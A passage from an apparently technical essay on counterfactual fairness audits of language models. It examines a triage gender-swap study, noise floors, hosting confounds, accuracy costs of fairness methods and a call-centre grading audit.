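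The flip rate can also depend on the setting. Karvonen and Marks began with simple hiring tests in which models told not to discriminate showed almost no bias. They kept those instructions and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and a request to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. If the same résumés appeared under both sets of names, a 12-point difference means that at least 12% of the pairs flipped. The request for the top 10% may have contributed by putting more candidates near the cut-off.

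At the bank that lends by postcode, an auditor can correctly conclude from a flip rate of zero that the model doesn't use the group recorded on the form. But the auditor would have to compare the two groups' approval rates to find the 60-point gap.

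## Gender swaps in emergency triage: one audit read in full

Triage nurses sort emergency patients by urgency. Most American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, for patients who need resuscitation, to level 5, for those who can safely wait. *EQUITRIAGE*, which Richard Young and Alice Matthews posted in May 2026, tests whether language models give a patient the same level when the file describes a woman as when it describes a man. Most of the problems in the previous sections appear in its results, and some change how those results should be interpreted.

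Young and Matthews made 9,368 patient files from 9,327 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. Each file lists the patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs, pain level and medications. The hospital's records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added first names typical of the patient's gender and race. They then changed only the name and gender. In one pair, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, becomes DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same symptoms. They excluded 22 files with complaints such as pregnancy or testicular pain, leaving 9,346 pairs.

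They ran the pairs through five models at temperature 0, with four prompts:

- The baseline prompt asks for a level and a brief justification.
- The step-by-step prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning first.
- The "debiased" prompt tells the model to ignore age, gender, race and name.
- The "blind" prompt uses the baseline wording but removes the patient's name, age and gender from the file.

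This produced 374,275 answers. Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute a flip rate below 5% to random variation and one above 15% to systematic bias.

The sample is roughly balanced across urgency levels and eight kinds of complaint. Level 1 patients make up 16.8% of it but only 5.9% of the hospital's patients, so the flip rates don't estimate how often a model would flip on the hospital's usual mix.

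### Baseline flip rates and their direction

A flip here is any change of level, so a change from 2 to 3 counts the same as a change from 1 to 5. To measure direction, Young and Matthews divided the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level by the number in which the man did. If this ratio is R, then

signed difference = flip rate × (R − 1) / (R + 1).

For DeepSeek-V3.1, that is 12.0% × 1.15 / 3.15, or about 4.4 points. In the table, a positive signed difference means that the flips went against women on balance:

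| Model | Flip rate | Ratio (95% interval) | Signed difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | +4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | +0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | −1.8 |

All five flip rates are above 5%. Nemotron's rate is more than three times DeepSeek's, but its net gap is less than half as large and goes against men. Nemotron and Mistral have the same ratio, but Nemotron's net gap is over three times as large because many more of its pairs flipped.

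Young and Matthews describe their bias as substantially larger than the roughly 2% gap in an earlier study, but they compare their ratios with a difference in percentage points. For the earlier study, *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate triage nurses' decisions and then swapped the patients' sex. In records from Bordeaux, 8.4% of pairs flipped, with a signed difference of 1.1 points against women, while in records from the same Boston hospital, 28.2% flipped, with a signed difference of 2.2 points. As ratios, these are about 1.30 and 1.17. So DeepSeek's gap is about twice the earlier Boston figure, Gemini's is slightly smaller than that figure, and the other three models had hardly any gap against women or had a gap against men.

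### Identical texts under the blind prompt

To make the blind version of a file, Young and Matthews deleted the whole line that gives the patient's name, age and gender, and changed any remaining pronouns to "they" or "their". In the example in their appendix, Keisha's and DeShawn's files differ only in that line, and the appendix prints one blinded version for the two of them. So unless the software missed a pronoun somewhere, both blinded texts in every pair are identical. The flip rate under the blind prompt is then the model's instability floor:

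| Model | Baseline flip rate | Blind flip rate | Ratio under the blind prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.22 (0.71 to 2.20) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.99 (0.82 to 1.18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.13) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.93 (0.84 to 1.04) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |

This is an inference from the appendix, and it differs from the published interpretation. Young and Matthews treat blinding as a remedy for bias and conclude that it worked very well for Gemini, left DeepSeek's flip rate unchanged and made Nemotron's worse. But a model can't react to the patient's gender if neither text gives it. The ratios also fit the inference, because all five intervals include 1, as they should if the two texts are the same.

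Blinding would also appear to work for any perfectly stable model, even one that treats women worse because of a proxy such as their medications.

If each model were as unstable under the baseline prompt as under the blind one, about 82% of all baseline flips would be noise, or about 65% excluding Nemotron. These estimates are rough because the floor can change with the prompt, as Nemotron's must have. Apart from sampling error, a flip rate can't be lower than the average of the two versions' floors, so Nemotron's baseline floor was at most about 44%, well below its 63.5% under the blind prompt. Removing the patient's age may have made the cases harder to judge.

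The preset 5% limit was supposed to indicate systematic bias, but it does not separate bias from noise. Three of the models exceeded it even when the texts were identical, and Nemotron's flip rate on those texts was four times the limit.

Young and Matthews tested noise directly once, by giving Gemini the same 500 files twice. It changed its answer on 2 of the 499 files that produced usable pairs, or 0.4%. They conclude that all the observed effects came from differences in the input. That is reasonable for Gemini, which was also very stable under the blind prompt, but they didn't run this test on the other four models. Bellibatlu and colleagues list the audit among those that lack a noise floor measured on the same cases in the same run, although the blind prompt seems to have measured something close to one by accident.

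In a later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews say that an auditor must measure the floor, meaning how often the answer changes when only the random seed does, before interpreting a difference as bias. They measured it this time, for 24 combinations of model and settings. Changing the patient's race or sex changed the answer only slightly more often than changing the seed did, by a median of half a percentage point.

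#### Why DeepSeek's direction is not noise

About 1,120 of DeepSeek's baseline pairs flipped, roughly 765 against women and 355 against men. Random variation between reruns would almost never produce such an uneven split, and the split was even under the blind prompt.

A bias of this size would barely raise the flip rate above the floor. Suppose a model's output varies between two neighbouring levels for 23% of patients and is always the same for the rest. For that 23%, it picks the less urgent level 59% of the time if the file describes a woman and 41% of the time if it describes a man. Two runs of the same text would then disagree for about 11% of all patients, and the woman's and man's versions would disagree for about 12%. But flips against women would be twice as common as flips against men, and the signed difference would be about 4 points. These hypothetical numbers are close to DeepSeek's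 actual results.

#### Why the models were so unstable

Rerun rates of 12% or more are surprising at temperature 0. Nemotron's rate of 63.5% is worse than the 50% that a coin toss between two levels would give.

One possible cause, which nobody has tested, is the way Young and Matthews ran Nemotron. They describe all five models as non-reasoning models, but NVIDIA's page for Nemotron, *nemotron-3-super-120b-a12b*, describes a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, and recommends a temperature of 1.0 for all tasks. SGLang's guide to running the model, *Nemotron3 Super*, says this mode is on by default. If it was on during the audit, the model may sometimes have reached its limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it gave an answer.

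Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano ran through OpenRouter, a service that can send requests to different hosting companies. In their later audit, Young and Matthews fixed one company for each model they ran through OpenRouter. Otherwise, the two versions of a patient's file could go to servers that run the same model differently.

### Changing the name and the gender separately

Young and Matthews also tried to find out whether the name or the stated gender caused the flips in Gemini and DeepSeek. They changed only the gender, changed only the name (from Keisha to Aaliyah, for example, both names of Black women), or removed the name and gender but kept the age. They compared each new answer with the model's answer to the original file:

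| Edit | Gemini flip rate | Gemini ratio | DeepSeek flip rate | DeepSeek ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender changed | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender changed | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name changed, same gender | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name and gender removed, age kept | 18.0% | 0.95 | 12.9% | 1.25 |

Oddly, changing only the gender or only the name flipped more of Gemini's decisions than changing both. Young and Matthews suggest that a name that matches the gender reinforces it and makes the model's answers steadier. This might explain the flips when only the gender changes, which can produce a man called Keisha. But changing only the name, from Keisha to Aaliyah for example, creates no mismatch, and it flipped almost as many decisions.

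A change of hosting service is a better explanation. Gemini's answers to the original files came from Ollama Cloud, while its answers to the three new versions came from OpenRouter. If the two services gave different levels to the same file about 18% of the time, almost any small edit would appear to flip about 18% of decisions. Three very different edits did have nearly the same flip rate. All of DeepSeek's answers came from Ollama Cloud, and its single edits didn't flip noticeably more decisions than the combined one. Young and Matthews disclose the change of service but still attribute Gemini's flips to the edits.

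Hosting can make that much difference. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, they ran Google's Gemma 3 12B on their own computer and through a hosting company. For a White man, with his race and sex stated, the model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers on their computer and 31% through the company. (The numerical precision and the formatting of the prompt also differed.)

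They could check the explanation for Gemini without new runs, because they already have OpenRouter's answers to the 500 files in the rerun test. Comparing these with Ollama Cloud's answers to the same files would show how often switching services alone changes the level.

The DeepSeek comparison is sounder, but its four flip rates are all close to the 11.9% that the model produced on identical texts, so the ratios are more useful. Changing only the gender gives a signed difference of about 2.4 points against women, compared with 4.4 when the name changes too, so the names probably add to the effect. Young and Matthews call the effect of names symmetric because the ratio for changing only the name was 1.02. But that edit replaced names only with others of the same gender, so it can't show what happens when a woman's name replaces a man's.

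They also conclude that the patient's age accounts for part of DeepSeek's bias, because the ratio was 1.25 with the age kept and 1.00 under the blind prompt, which removes it. But these two ratios are not comparable. The 1.00 was measured between two blinded texts, which are identical, and the 1.25 between a text without the name and gender and an original that has both. If they had removed the name and gender from both versions and kept the age, those texts would also have been identical, and the ratio should have been about 1 regardless of how age affects DeepSeek's output.

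### Chest pain and older patients

DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where 91 pairs flipped against women and 10 against men. If chest pain makes up about an eighth of the pairs, as the sampling plan suggests, the flip rate was about 9% and the signed difference about 7 points. On that estimate, DeepSeek flipped less often on chest pain than overall, but the signed difference was larger. Gemini's chest-pain flips also went mostly against women, by 4.83 to 1. For psychiatric complaints, the ratios were only 1.45 to 1 for DeepSeek and 1.20 to 1 for Gemini, although Young and Matthews had predicted one of the largest gaps there too.

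Heart disease is more common in middle-aged men than in women of the same age, so a doctor might defend part of the chest-pain gap. But *EQUITRIAGE* cites evidence that women with heart attacks received less thorough tests than men, and that among heart attack patients under 50, women were more than twice as likely as men to die in hospital. A model that rates a woman's chest pain as less urgent may repeat a known mistake. DeepSeek also disadvantaged women on abdominal pain, by 2.41 to 1, although possible complications of pregnancy would, if anything, make a younger woman's case more urgent.

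The results also varied with the patient's age. These are the signed differences at baseline, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios:

| Model | 18 to 44 | 45 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +4.1 | +5.8 | +3.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.6 | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | −1.1 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | −3.4 | +1.0 | −2.5 |

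If each age band holds about 3,000 pairs, the sampling error is a little over one point either way for the first four models and about two for Nemotron. GPT-4.1-Nano looked almost neutral overall, with a gap of 0.5 points, but it probably rated older women as less urgent than older men. Young and Matthews note the opposite age pattern in the human evidence on heart attacks, where the gap in deaths is largest among younger patients. An auditor who checked only the groups where human bias is best documented could therefore have missed the gap among older patients.

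DeepSeek's ratio was highest for Hispanic patients, at 2.79, and lowest for Black patients, at 1.92. Only about 8% of the hospital's patients were Hispanic, so that difference may well be due to chance.

### Hospital admissions and nurses' ratings

Young and Matthews also tested calibration. They compared the hospital's admission rates for women and men whom a model had put at the same level, counting transfers and deaths as admissions. DeepSeek's largest gap at any level was 1.3 percentage points. At level 2, for example, the hospital had admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men. DeepSeek tied with Gemini for the smallest gap of the five models, well under the preset limit of 3 points, even though it had the strongest bias against women in the paired test.

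The loan example at the start showed that a model can pass a calibration test and still flip often, so the two results are compatible. But the calibration figure may not describe real women and men. Nearly every patient appears twice in the audit's 18,714 texts, once as a woman and once as a man, and the calculation seems to have used all the texts. If so, the two groups contain the same people with the same admissions, and a calibration gap can arise only when the model gives the two versions of a patient different triage levels.

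The small gaps also suggest this. Gemini put only 1.6% of files at level 1. Among the original files alone, that would be about 150 people, and chance would produce an average gap of about five points between the women and men in that group, but Gemini's largest gap at any level was 1.3 points.

The audit's other group measure was the gap between the shares of women and men whom a model put at level 1 or 2. DeepSeek again had the largest gap at baseline, 2.4 percentage points, which was within the preset limit of 5. An auditor who used only these two group measures would have passed DeepSeek.

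Young and Matthews used a version of Cohen's kappa to measure how well the models agreed with the nurses who had originally rated the patients. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when perfect, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Gemini scored highest at 0.598, matching the nurse exactly for 44.3% of patients and coming within one level for 92.7%. The other models scored between 0.436 and 0.535. Guerra-Adames and colleagues cite studies in which human experts using structured triage systems agreed with each other at 0.61 to 0.81.

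Gemini assigned level 2 to 78% of the patients whom nurses had rated level 1. This type of error is the models' most serious, but it has nothing to do with gender, and it doesn't add to the flip rate when a model makes it for both the woman's and the man's version. Some disagreement with the nurses was inevitable because the files leave out much of what a nurse would notice, such as how the patient looks and whether they can walk.

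The nurses' ratings may be biased too. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) used public records of visits to a single US hospital between 2011 and 2019, the same years as the Boston data. Men were more likely than women to get an urgent rating, even after adjustment for vital signs and diagnoses. If some of that difference was bias, a model that reproduced it could match the nurses' ratings more closely.

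### Fairness instructions and step-by-step reasoning

The other two prompts changed the flip rates a lot, but not always the direction. Each cell gives the flip rate and then the signed difference in points:

| Model | Baseline | Debiased prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0%, +4.4 | 11.3%, +4.1 | 57.5%, +8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7%, +1.7 | 11.7%, +0.6 | 11.6%, 0.0 |
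| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9%, +0.5 | 38.1%, −4.2 | 46.9%, −3.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7%, −0.5 | 34.3%, +0.8 | 46.9%, +0.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8%, −1.8 | 48.9%, −1.0 | 63.9%, −3.4 |

Telling the models to ignore gender reduced Gemini's net gap by about two thirds without reducing its agreement with the nurses, but it hardly changed DeepSeek's gap. The flip rates of GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral rose sharply. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction drew the models' attention to gender. Mistral's extra flips went almost equally in both directions, so they could just as well be noise, and the audit has no rerun rate for this prompt. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4.1-Nano, whose net gap went from almost zero to 4.2 points against men, nearly as large as DeepSeek's baseline gap against women.

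Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced every model's agreement with the nurses and raised four of the five flip rates. DeepSeek's signed difference nearly doubled, and the gap between the shares of women and men at level 1 or 2 rose from 2.4 to 7.5 points. Its ratio still fell, from 2.15 to 1.35, because there were so many more flips in both directions.

Under this prompt, Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1, and its kappa fell from 0.598 to 0.006. Its flip rate of 11.6% was almost the same as at baseline, but Young and Matthews rightly warn against drawing conclusions from that. If Gemini had given its other 7% of answers to patients at random, about 13% of pairs would have flipped, so which patients it left out of level 1 seems to have been largely random.

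Young and Matthews think the models overrated urgency because they had to list every risk factor. Another possibility is that the software misread the answers. The prompt set out four numbered steps, and the model had to finish with a level. If an answer reached the 1,024-token limit before giving that level, a program searching for a number from 1 to 5 could have picked up the "1" from the first step. The paper doesn't describe how the software extracted the levels. It reports only five unreadable answers in the whole audit, which would be surprisingly few if many had been cut short and the program had accepted only a final level. Reading a few dozen of Gemini's answers would probably show whether this happened.

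## Flip rates and predictive accuracy

In the triage audit, asking for step-by-step reasoning made every model agree less with the nurses and raised four of the five flip rates. A developer who removed that request would improve both accuracy and consistency. In other cases, a model can't flip less without becoming less accurate, because the attribute carries information about the outcome that the rest of the file lacks.

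### What it costs to ignore an attribute

Suppose a model predicts an outcome Y, such as whether a borrower will repay (1 for yes, 0 for no). Its inputs are the features X in the file and a protected attribute A, which is also 0 or 1. An attribute edit changes A and leaves X alone. If that edit never changes the model's prediction, the prediction depends only on X.

Among people with the same features, let q be the share with A = 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the mean outcomes of those with A = 1 and A = 0. To minimise squared error, a model that sees A predicts m₁ for one group and m₀ for the other. The best model that ignores A predicts the overall average for everyone:

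E[Y | X] = qm₁ + (1 − q)m₀.

This differs from m₁ by (1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) and from m₀ by q(m₁ − m₀), ignoring the sign. Squaring the two differences and weighting them by the size of each group gives

extra squared error = q(1 − q)²(m₁ − m₀)² + (1 − q)q²(m₁ − m₀)² = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)².

The total extra error is the average of this quantity over all the files. For example, if q = 0.5, m₁ = 0.6 and m₀ = 0.4, the extra error is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, which raises the squared error from 0.24 to 0.25. The effect on yes-or-no decisions is large even though this increase is small. A model that uses A predicts yes for the first group and no for the second, and is right 60% of the time. A model that ignores A must make the same prediction for both groups, and is right 50% of the time.

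The extra error is zero when m₁ = m₀, because A then adds no predictive information to the rest of the file. It is also close to zero when q is near 0 or 1, because the other features then nearly reveal the attribute. With q = 0.95 and the same two means, it is only 0.0019. This second case is less reassuring, because a developer who deletes the attribute loses hardly any accuracy, but the model can still use the other features as a proxy.

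### Which flips are cheap to remove

Ignoring A reduces the accuracy of decisions only where m₁ and m₀ are on opposite sides of the cut-off. Take a cut-off of 0.5, with m₁ above it and m₀ below. The most accurate model flips on every file with those features. To stop it flipping, the developer must choose yes for everyone or no for everyone, and the loss of accuracy is the smaller of

(1 − q)(1 − 2m₀) and q(2m₁ − 1).

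These are some examples:

| Share with A = 1 | m₁ | m₀ | Extra squared error | Best accuracy using A | Best accuracy ignoring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.0001 | 51% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.0036 | 60% | 58% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

In the second row, the attribute affects the squared error as much as in the first, but the best decision is yes for both groups, so the most accurate model's decision doesn't flip.

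The third row describes borderline applicants. If they make up a tenth of all applicants, removing their flips lowers the overall flip rate by ten percentage points but accuracy by only a tenth of a point. A developer who starts with these cases can therefore remove many flips before the loss of accuracy becomes noticeable.

In the last row, a flip is a mistake. Both groups repay 60% of the time, so a model that approves a file under one name and refuses it under another would be more accurate if it approved both. Many of the flips in audits of language models are probably like this, because auditors try to choose cases in which the attribute shouldn't matter.

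### The cost of full counterfactual fairness

A causal counterfactual also changes the features that the attribute influences, so the calculation has to compare different people. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked out the minimum loss of predictive accuracy in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*. They assume that the background variables U are independent of the attribute, and that a person's attribute and file together determine U exactly. Each person then has exactly one counterpart in the other group.

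They proved that the best counterfactually fair prediction is a weighted average of two ordinary ones:

fair prediction = (share of people in the person's own group × best prediction for the person) + (share in the other group × best prediction for the counterpart).

Suppose the most accurate model gives Ruth, who earns $36,000, a 50% chance of repaying and gives her male counterpart, who earns $44,000, a 70% chance. If half of all applicants are women, the fair model gives each a 60% chance.

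The minimum extra squared error has the same form as before:

extra squared error = p(1 − p) × the average of (m₁ − m₀)² over U.

Here p is the share of all people with A = 1, and m₁ and m₀ are now the mean outcomes of people with the same background variables, not the same features. If every woman's chance of repaying is 20 points below her counterpart's, as Ruth's is, the increase in error is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. For models that minimise cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities, the minimum increase is the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), which measures how much information the attribute adds about the outcome once U is known. With chances of 60% and 40% and groups of equal size, that is about 0.02. If the assumptions hold, no method can achieve perfect counterfactual fairness with a smaller increase in error.

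Counterfactual fairness can reduce predictive accuracy more or less than ignoring the attribute does, depending on what determines the outcome. In the invented salary equation, men earn $8,000 more than women with the same background variable u. If repayment depends only on salary, ignoring sex doesn't reduce accuracy, because salary contains all the useful information. Counterfactual fairness does reduce it, because the model must give Ruth and her counterpart the same prediction even though they would repay at different rates. If repayment depends only on u, a counterfactually fair model loses no accuracy, but a model that ignores sex does. A woman who earns $40,000 has u = 10 and a man with the same salary has u = 2, so she is the better risk, but a model that ignores sex can't tell them apart.

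Zhou and colleagues tested the theory on four synthetic datasets with known counterfactuals. Their method and two earlier ones gave each person and their counterpart the same prediction, and theirs had the smallest error of the three. A model with no fairness constraint was more accurate, as the theorem requires. When they added random errors to the counterfactuals, the fair methods tended to become less fair and less accurate. They also proved a limit on this loss of fairness. If the estimated counterpart's features are off by at most ε, and the model's prediction changes by at most L per unit change in the features, the average gap between the two predictions is at most Lε.

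They then used simulated law students, because nobody knows the true counterfactuals of real ones. A version of their method that also trained on estimated counterparts was fairer and had lower error than the earlier fair methods. The ordinary model again had the lowest error and the worst fairness. The law-school predictor that Kusner and colleagues built on "knowledge" alone also lost some accuracy. None of these results measures how much accuracy would be lost for real people, because the counterfactuals in each come from assumed equations or a simulation.

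### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

In 2018, Garg and colleagues compared three ways to make a toxicity classifier less sensitive to the group that a comment mentions. Words such as "gay" appeared relatively often in the toxic comments used for training, and earlier research had found that a classifier could wrongly learn to treat the word itself as a warning sign. They tried these remedies:

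- Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the classifier knows that the comment mentions a group but not which one.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped, and gives each copy the same label as the original.
- Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the classifier during training for scoring two versions of a comment differently.

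Logit pairing minimises

prediction error + λ × the sum of |g(x) − g(x′)| over the training comments,

where x′ is a randomly chosen swapped version of comment x. The function g gives the logit, which is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability, and the developer chooses the weight λ. Probabilities of 98% and 2%, which the baseline gave to "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so that pair would add 7.8λ to the total. Probabilities of 60% and 40% would add only 0.8λ.

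Blindness guarantees identical scores when a single listed word changes. But it doesn't guarantee them for "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", and it forces the classifier to give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" the same score. Logit pairing is more flexible because the developer can choose which pairs to include. In one variant, Garg and colleagues applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where the group named is less likely to matter.

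The researchers trained small neural networks on Wikipedia comments from a public set of 160,000. They used 35 identity terms in training and held back 12 others to test whether the benefit carried over to new words. They report that blindness and logit pairing both dealt with the problem and that none of the methods significantly harmed accuracy.

I would treat the claim about accuracy with some caution. Accuracy was measured on Wikipedia comments, but fairness was measured on comments from another forum, where identity groups are mentioned more often. If the logit-paired classifier lost accuracy only on comments about these groups, the Wikipedia result would barely change. It missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline caught, which suggests some loss of this kind.

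### Selective counterfactual consistency

Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, use a similar penalty when several institutions train a model together. In their example, a bank holds account histories, an employer holds income records and a credit bureau holds risk indicators, and none of them shares its raw data. Their method, selective counterfactual consistency, requires the institutions to sort features into three kinds:

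- Features that the protected attribute doesn't influence stay the same in both versions.
- Permitted features, which the attribute influences but which policy allows the model to use, change to values that are plausible for the other group.
- Forbidden proxies also stay the same in both versions, but the training discourages the model from using them to reveal the attribute.

A statistical test suggests which features belong where, and people make the final decision. Training then penalises any difference between the model's predictions for the two versions.

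The method was tested on German Credit with age as the protected attribute, on heart disease records with sex, and on a version of COMPAS with race. In the "shifted" rows, the mix of groups differs between parts of the data. The ranges are for four other fairness methods:

| Data | Flip rate | Flip rates of other methods | Accuracy | Accuracy of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.09% | 0.68–1.56% | 72.2% | 71.8–73.5% |
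| German Credit, shifted | 0.12% | 6.24–8.22% | 72.4% | 72.0–73.2% |
| Heart disease | 2.11% | 9.13–12.60% | 98.2% | 88.4–97.1% |
| Heart disease, shifted | 0.05% | 0.83–15.21% | 94.9% | 81.5–85.6% |
| COMPAS | 0.02% | 0.55–0.66% | 97.0% | about 97.1% |
| COMPAS, shifted | 0.02% | 0.34–0.57% | 97.2% | 97.5–97.6% |

The new method had the lowest flip rate every time. Its accuracy was up to about a point below that of the best alternative on German Credit and less than half a point below on COMPAS. It was the most accurate method on the heart data.

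These numbers don't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer, because the comparison includes no model trained without a fairness method. The gain on the heart data may come from longer training, because Wasif and colleagues trained their own model for 150 to 300 passes through the data and the others for at most 80. On German Credit, all five methods are only slightly more accurate than a model that approves everyone, which would be right about 70% of the time and never flip a decision.

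None of the models receives the protected attribute, so editing it would not change any of their decisions. The pairs in this test instead differ in the permitted features and have the same forbidden proxies, so a model that relied entirely on a proxy would have a flip rate of zero.

Wasif and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on German Credit. Without the consistency penalty, the flip rate was 0.63% and accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 0.11% and 71.9% for the full method in the same experiment. So the penalty removed about five flips per 1,000 people with no visible loss of accuracy. The flips in the earlier table that could be removed with little loss of accuracy would produce the same pattern, but accuracy varied by about two points between training runs, so a small loss would have been hard to see.

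### Letting fixed rules decide

A company that buys access to a language model usually can't retrain it, but it can limit what the model decides. Basu and Chakraborty tried this in ICE-GUARD, where the model only extracts features from the case and fixed rules turn them into a decision. For a loan, the model might extract the applicant's income and debts, and a rule might approve anyone who earns at least $40,000 and owes less than a third of that. A name can then affect the decision only by changing what the model extracts. This helped seven of the nine models they tested but made GPT-5.2 worse.

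A split like this can raise the flip rate when a feature requires judgement. Suppose the model rates a reference letter from 1 to 5, and the rule requires at least a 4. If changing the name moves the rating from 4 to 3, the decision flips, although a model weighing the whole file might have reached the same decision both times. I don't know whether this happened with GPT-5.2.

Fixed rules can also remove flips by discarding evidence. In the example of the JP Morgan analyst and the blogger, a rule that used the rating but not its source would never flip when the source changed. But it would ignore the difference between a 60% and a 50% chance that the shares do well, which would add 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025 to the average squared error if the two sources are equally common.

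### Eighteen models grading call-centre workers

The contact-centre audit by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured flip rates and accuracy on the same task. Its 3,000 transcripts came from 12 industries, and the calls averaged about 20 minutes. Language models answered 30 yes-or-no questions that call centres use, such as whether the worker resolved the customer's problem or avoided helping. Ten of the questions were fairly objective and twenty were more subjective, and the correct answers were balanced between yes and no. The audit measured accuracy against the majority label from three trained annotators, who labelled each item independently.

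The researchers made 13 kinds of edit, including changes to the worker's identity, to background information placed above the transcript, and to the worker's way of speaking. These are flip rates averaged over the 18 models:

| What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Coaching notes from earlier reviews | 16.4% |
| Ethnicity, name and linguistic cues | 9.7% |
| Information about the customer | 9.6% |
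| Religion, name and linguistic cues | 9.2% |
| Worker's past scores | 9.0% |
| Directness | 7.6% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Gender | 6.8% |
| Religion, name only | 6.3% |
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.0% |

Average flip rates across all these edits ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Because they cover all the edits, these averages are not rates of discrimination. Larger models usually had lower rates, but not always. In Amazon's Nova family, the rates were 6.9% for Premier, 9.9% for Pro, 10.8% for Lite and 10.2% for Micro, the smallest.

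The coaching notes caused the most flips. A model that reads "needs more empathy" before it grades a call seems to look for a lack of empathy. An earlier review can be weak evidence about an unclear passage, especially since the speech-recognition software got about 11% of the words wrong. But the grade is meant to reflect the current call, and workers will struggle to escape old criticism if it lowers every new grade.

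#### The control row

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also ran the unedited transcripts repeatedly to measure each model's instability floor, the rate at which its output changes without any edit. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a floor of 0% and a flip rate of 10.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet had 1.3% and 5.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 had 9.0% and 10.9%. Every model's flip rate was above its floor, so the researchers conclude that the models respond systematically to the edits.

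That is convincing for Haiku but much less so for DeepSeek-R1, whose flip rate is less than two points above its floor. Subtracting the floor doesn't rank the models fairly either, because a modest shift barely raises a noisy model's flip rate, while even a tiny shift can flip a borderline answer in a perfectly stable model.

The reruns also don't measure how often harmless rewording would flip an answer. Changing the worker's politeness or formality flipped about as many answers as changing the worker's gender. These tone edits aren't a clean control, because they can change the right answer to a question about tone. Still, the similarity makes it hard to attribute all the flips after a name change to gender or ethnicity.

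#### The fairness prompts

For eight of the models, the researchers added instructions about avoiding bias to the prompt. The flip rate fell for seven of them and rose slightly for the eighth, with an average fall of 2.4 points. Five of the results are below, with the new rates calculated from the published changes:

| Model | Original prompt | Fairness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.4% | 2.9% |
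| Nova Pro | 9.9% | 6.2% |
| Nova Lite | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.0% | 11.7% |

Of the other three, Llama 4 Maverick improved the most, by 4.2 points. These reductions are useful for a few lines of text, but Mayilvaghanan and colleagues rightly call them preliminary. The published comparison reports changes in flip rates and scores but not in accuracy, and a prompt that made a model answer "yes" more often could also lower its flip rate. A similar instruction in the triage audit sharply raised the flip rates of two models, so a developer needs to test the prompt on the model that will use it.

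#### Accuracy and flip rate

Models with similar accuracy had quite different flip rates. The reason is easier to see if we divide each model's mistakes into two kinds. When the edit doesn't change the right answer to a yes-or-no question, every discordant pair contains exactly one wrong answer. So

average error rate = half the flip rate + the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong.

The last two columns below apply this formula to the published figures, on the assumption that each model was about as accurate on the edited transcripts as on the originals:

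| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Errors from flips | Errors in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 8.5% | 4.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 81.2% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 15.7% |
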